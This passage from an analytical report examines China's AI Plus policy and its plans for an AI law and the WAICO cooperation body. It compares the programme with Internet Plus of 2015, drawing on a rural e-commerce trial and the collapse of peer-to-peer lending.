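The government has sounded more eager to pass an AI law, though it has set no date for any of its promises. In May the State Council put faster work on comprehensive AI legislation on its own agenda, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). On 31 July the NDRC promised to speed up the AI Law, according to the technology site IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 3 November NDRC official Wang Ruomeng again promised faster work on a "basic and comprehensive"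 law, along with safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life. China still had no national AI law at that point, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

Some local legislatures have already made their own rules. Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) presents these as a way to explore options for more forward-looking national regulation of AI safety. Local rules could show lawmakers what works before they regulate the whole country, though companies operating in several cities may have to follow different rules in the meantime.

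In the Opinions on new quality productive forces of 9 October 2026, the Central Committee and the State Council repeated the call to build a system of monitoring, warning and emergency response so that AI is "safe, reliable and controllable", as Zhang quoted it. The wording is almost the same as Xi's in April 2025, so it confirms the policy but is not evidence that the system exists.

A week later the State Council asked for stronger risk assessment and for measures that differ by industry, category and grade, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language account. The 2025 Opinions had already called for graded management and, separately, for sector-specific policies. The new request combines the two, which suggests a scheme like Pan's, in which a hospital would face stricter rules than a games company. The official account does not specify which industries would come first or who would write the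 rules.

### The global clause

The last of the six areas in the Opinions is global cooperation. The State Council describes AI as an "international public good that benefits humanity" and supports the United Nations as the "primary channel" for governing it. It also wants countries to work together to assess and respond to the risks of AI applications. Most of the practical help it mentions is for development rather than safety.

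The main result so far is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025, a month before the Opinions. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. The ministry describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". The ministry's summary includes no mention of a duty for members to test models or report accidents.

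WAICO fits awkwardly with the promise to treat the UN as the main channel because it operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) pointed out. It does follow the purposes of the UN Charter, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. It could support the UN's work by training officials and sharing technology, but with headquarters in China and members China recruited, it could also become a rival place for setting standards.

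Wang told China Daily that WAICO had 38 founding members by 3 November and that China was still working to make it operational. The NPC Standing Committee ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, told China Daily that lasting results would take sustained practical cooperation as well as broad agreement on principles. He expects WAICO to combine governance with development, and considers technical help for countries with limited AI capabilities part of its role.

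## How does AI Plus differ from the "Internet Plus" policy of 2015?

Internet Plus (互联网+) was a government programme for spreading internet technology through China's economy and public services. Premier Li Keqiang announced it on 5 March 2015 in his Government Work Report (State Council 2015, in English). He promised an "Internet Plus" action plan to bring the mobile internet, cloud computing, big data and connected devices into manufacturing. He also encouraged e-commerce, industrial networks and internet banking, and promised to guide internet companies as they expanded abroad. Li Qiang named no sectors in his clause on AI Plus nine years later.

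The NDRC and ten other ministries began drafting the policy that same month, according to USITO's *NDRC and MIIT Provide Detail for 'Internet Plus' Action Plan*, a notice from a trade group for American technology companies. In Guiding Opinions dated 1 July, the State Council (2015) set out eleven actions on entrepreneurship, manufacturing, agriculture, energy, finance, public services, logistics, e-commerce, transport, the environment and, last, artificial intelligence. The AI action called for computing clusters for deep learning, large stores of training data, and smarter cars, home appliances, wearables and robots. Most of these products are also on the 2025 list of smart terminals.

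In May 2016 the AI action got a detailed plan, the Three-Year Action Plan for "Internet Plus" Artificial Intelligence. Its nine projects ranged from core research and shared training data to drones, security systems and industrial robots. The plan aimed for an AI market on the order of 100 billion yuan by 2018. It also called for AI trials in manufacturing, education, transport, healthcare and public administration, which AI Plus covers too. The government was therefore trying to spread AI through the economy almost eight years before Li Qiang named the effort AI Plus.

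### The two texts compared

| | Internet Plus | AI Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Time from work report to Opinions | About four months, March to July 2015 | Over seventeen months, March 2024 to August 2025 |
| Scope | Eleven actions, mostly for single sectors | Six broad areas, including science and global cooperation |
| Targets | Goals in words for 2018 and 2025 | Adoption rates above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 |
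| Responsibility | A list of ministries under each action; a joint conference led by the NDRC | Coordination by the NDRC under Party leadership; no other ministry named |
| Main risks | Network security, personal data, monopolies | Black-box models, hallucination, bias; monitoring and emergency response |

The timing differs partly because the two premiers promised different things. Li Keqiang announced a plan, which then had to be written, while Li Qiang announced an initiative that local governments could start without a national document. The wait may have improved the August 2025 Opinions, which gave AI agents a central place that the State Council might not have given them a year earlier.

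The goals for Internet Plus were so vague that officials could hardly fail to meet them. By 2018 the internet was to become "a major means for providing public services", and by 2025 Internet Plus was to be an important driving force for innovation and development. AI Plus has target adoption rates, which are an improvement even though adoption is not defined, because outsiders can at least ask what rate was reached.

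The 2015 text was clearer about who was responsible. The State Council listed the ministries in charge of each action and stated that the first on the list would lead. For internet finance, that was the central bank. Some lists were long, though, and the one for public services had 13 bodies, including the office that handles citizens' complaints. In 2025 the State Council left this division of work to later plans, so the Opinions don't indicate which ministry would be responsible for a failure in AI-assisted diagnosis, for example.

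The NDRC coordinated both programmes. In 2015 it worked through a joint conference of ministries, which had its own office and a committee of outside experts. The 2025 Opinions include an instruction to keep to the Party's leadership throughout, which the 2015 text lacks. This fits Chen Gang's view that the government now follows the Party line closely. But if he is right, the same wording should appear in documents on any subject, so it is weak evidence about AI policy in particular.

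The change in how the government handles risk matters more. In 2015 the State Council told officials to remove as many checks before market entry as possible and to supervise companies once they were operating. It also wanted stricter enforcement of the anti-monopoly law. The 2025 Opinions keep the system of security assessment and filing, which for many public AI services comes before launch. They have no clause on monopolies, though a few companies could come to dominate large models too. They also omit the 2015 warning to local governments against "blind construction and duplicate investment". That warning would still have been useful, given how many places Chongqing alone has chosen for robot and smart-car clusters.

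### Connecting people or doing the work

The usual explanation is that the internet connects people and AI does some of the work. Geopolitechs gave the example of Didi, the ride-hailing company, which matched passengers with empty cars but left the cars unchanged. Ride-hailing software locates the passenger and nearby drivers, chooses a driver, handles the payment and leaves the rest to the driver. A self-driving car has to deal with every junction and pedestrian itself, and its mistakes could kill someone rather than make them wait ten minutes longer.

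Zhang and Huo (2025) made a similar distinction in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. Zhang Yaqin is a professor at Tsinghua University, and Huo Fupeng is the NDRC research director who spoke of a "critical window" for AI. In their account, Internet Plus made production more efficient by passing information along a network, and AI Plus adds the ability to apply and create knowledge. They added that AI used to handle only specific tasks in specific settings but can now apply what it has learned to new ones.

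The 2015 Opinions do not fit this contrast very well, because they went well beyond connecting buyers with sellers. One of the programme's main aims was to move the internet from consumption into production. The State Council wanted manufacturing to move towards smart factories and to use industrial robots and 3D printing in production. It also wanted energy companies to use data to predict equipment faults, and livestock farms to diagnose disease automatically.

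The slogans better describe which parts of Internet Plus became famous. Geopolitechs gives the examples of food delivery, taxis and online shopping, which are all consumer services. But the 2025 energy plan again included predicting equipment faults. Officials may have repeated this goal because progress was slow or because AI now does the job better, but the documents don't show which. The obstacles also seem similar. At the State Council's *Policy briefing* (2015), NDRC vice-chairman Lin Nianxiu complained that traditional industries resisted the internet and that internet companies didn't understand those industries. Ten years later, the NDRC was still worried about matching technology suppliers with customers.

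### What did Internet Plus achieve?

The effect of a policy that begins across a whole country at once is hard to measure, because no part of the country is left for comparison. In *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Singer (2025) treated Internet Plus as a success. He described a formula in which the central government signals what it wants, local governments and private investors fund projects, and enough of those projects survive to make the economy grow. He cited annual economic growth of more than 6% from 2015 until the pandemic, and a rise in China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017.

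Neither figure shows what the policy caused. China's economy had grown faster than that before 2015. Singer noted that the venture capital industry was already expanding rapidly when the government redirected it, and one exceptional year of funding could reflect a few very large deals. E-commerce was also well established by then. *Connecting the Countryside via E-Commerce* (Couture, Faber and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than 400 million people in China were buying and selling online by 2015, up from almost none in 2000.

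Couture and colleagues also ran a randomised trial of a national programme to bring e-commerce to villages. Rural e-commerce was one of the tasks in the 2015 Opinions, but the programme started in 2014, so the trial did not test Internet Plus itself. A large e-commerce company built warehouses near county towns, fully subsidised deliveries to and from the villages, and put a terminal in each village with a manager to help people buy and sell.

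The researchers randomly chose 60 of 100 villages in Anhui, Henan and Guizhou provinces to receive the programme and kept the other 40 for comparison. They surveyed households before it began and again a year later. The company set up in only 38 of the 60, mostly because some of the people chosen as managers turned the job down, and it also set up in 5 of the comparison villages. Couture and colleagues allowed for this in their estimates.

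They found no significant effect on incomes. The benefit came from a drop of about 5% in the cost of retail goods for households that used the service. Only about 15% of households used it, and they tended to be younger, richer and more remote than the rest. The average saving across the whole village was less than 1%. A year is a short time to build a business, but the company's records for about 12,000 villages, some going back more than two years, also showed no surge in sales from the villages.

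The result matters because the case for rural e-commerce had rested on success stories. By 2018 the shopping platform Taobao had named more than 3,000 places with high online sales "Taobao Villages". Couture and colleagues concluded that such places do not represent the countryside as a whole. The model factories of AI Plus may be similarly unrepresentative of other factories.

### Online lending

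Peer-to-peer lending is the best example of what could go wrong. Peer-to-peer websites matched savers with people or small firms that wanted loans, without a bank in between. In 2015, the State Council wanted internet finance to "develop rapidly" by 2018 and encouraged internet companies to offer new financial products, but it also asked for better supervision, investor protection and measures to stop risks from spreading.

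The danger was already visible that July, when Beijing Review (2015) reported that 419 more platforms had run into trouble since January, 7.5 times as many as in the same period of 2014. On 18 July, less than three weeks after the date of the Opinions, ten government bodies issued guidance on internet finance. *China Sets the Rules for Internet Finance*, written by Borst for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, explains that the guidance combined promotion with measures against fraud and illegal fundraising. The central bank clarified only then that the banking regulator was responsible for online lending.

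The Opinions did not start the peer-to-peer lending boom. *Why did the Peer-to-peer Lending Market Fail in China?* (Huang, 2022) puts annual lending at $5.5 billion in 2013, $23.8 billion in 2014, $97.6 billion in 2015, $201 billion in 2016 and $328 billion in 2017. Lending had already quadrupled in 2014, the year before the policy, and its growth rate fell after 2015, although the amounts at risk kept rising. Official encouragement may have reassured some savers, but these figures don't measure how many.

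Huang, an economist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, blames the collapse mainly on a change in what the platforms did. A website that only connects borrowers and lenders owes the lender nothing if the borrower fails to pay. As competition grew after 2012, Chinese platforms began to promise lenders their money back, and by 2016 almost all of them had become unlicensed banks in effect. Many had little skill in managing risk and reserves so small that a few bad loans could use them up, and then frightened lenders would all try to withdraw at once.

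Fraud made the problem worse. Huang counts 6,292 platform failures. The owners fled in 19% of them, and regulators investigated another 6% for possible fraud. Ezubao, which collapsed in December 2015, left about 895,000 lenders with 38 billion yuan in unpaid loans.

The government began a crackdown on P2P lending platforms in 2016. Their number fell from a peak of about 5,000 to zero by mid-November 2020, according to Xinhua's *China's P2P platform number falls to zero* (2020). In August 2020, investors were still owed more than 800 billion yuan. Police had recovered assets worth just over 80 billion yuan by February 2021, according to Tang's Caixin report *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021).

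### Is 2015 a good guide to AI Plus?

Zhang and Huo call AI Plus a "continuation and deepening" of the same technological revolution. As an NDRC official, Huo has a reason to present AI Plus as the next step after a success. The United States Studies Centre also sees continuity, but with the national AI plan of 2017 rather than Internet Plus. Geopolitechs expected that meeting the 2027 target would require adoption as fast as that of mobile payments between 2015 and 2018.

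Singer expects the Internet Plus formula to work badly for AI Plus and most projects to stall. Mobile payments and food delivery already worked in 2015, so companies mainly needed money to find customers and build delivery networks. A hospital that wants to use AI may need months or years to adapt it to medical routines, regulations and existing computer systems. Investors would have to wait for their returns, and Singer found them unwilling to do so. Funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell to $4.7 billion in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest in a decade.

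Singer's technical argument is strong, and it agrees with what Yang Chao told China Daily about factories. His financial argument is weaker, because a steelmaker such as Baowu can pay for an AI system from its own budget and the state can order its companies to invest. He is right, though, that many local governments are short of money. He also took the 2030 target to mean AI applications across 90% of large parts of the economy, but the State Council's target is narrower and may be much easier to meet.

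The record of Internet Plus is therefore a fair guide to how consumers will respond to AI Plus. They will probably adopt AI phones and assistants quickly, as they did payment apps, and would have adopted many of these products without a policy. The record is a poor guide to hospitals and factories, where each installation needs its own development work and a few famous successes may again hide modest average gains.

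Online lending shows more specifically the risk of letting products spread before anyone has decided who should supervise them. Regulators have done better with AI companions, which already have their own rules. AI agents are closer to the lending platforms of 2015, because the government began promoting agents when its rules gave little guidance on what they may do. An agent that only compares loans leaves the decision to a person, but one that can also move the customer's money needs rules on who pays for its mistakes.
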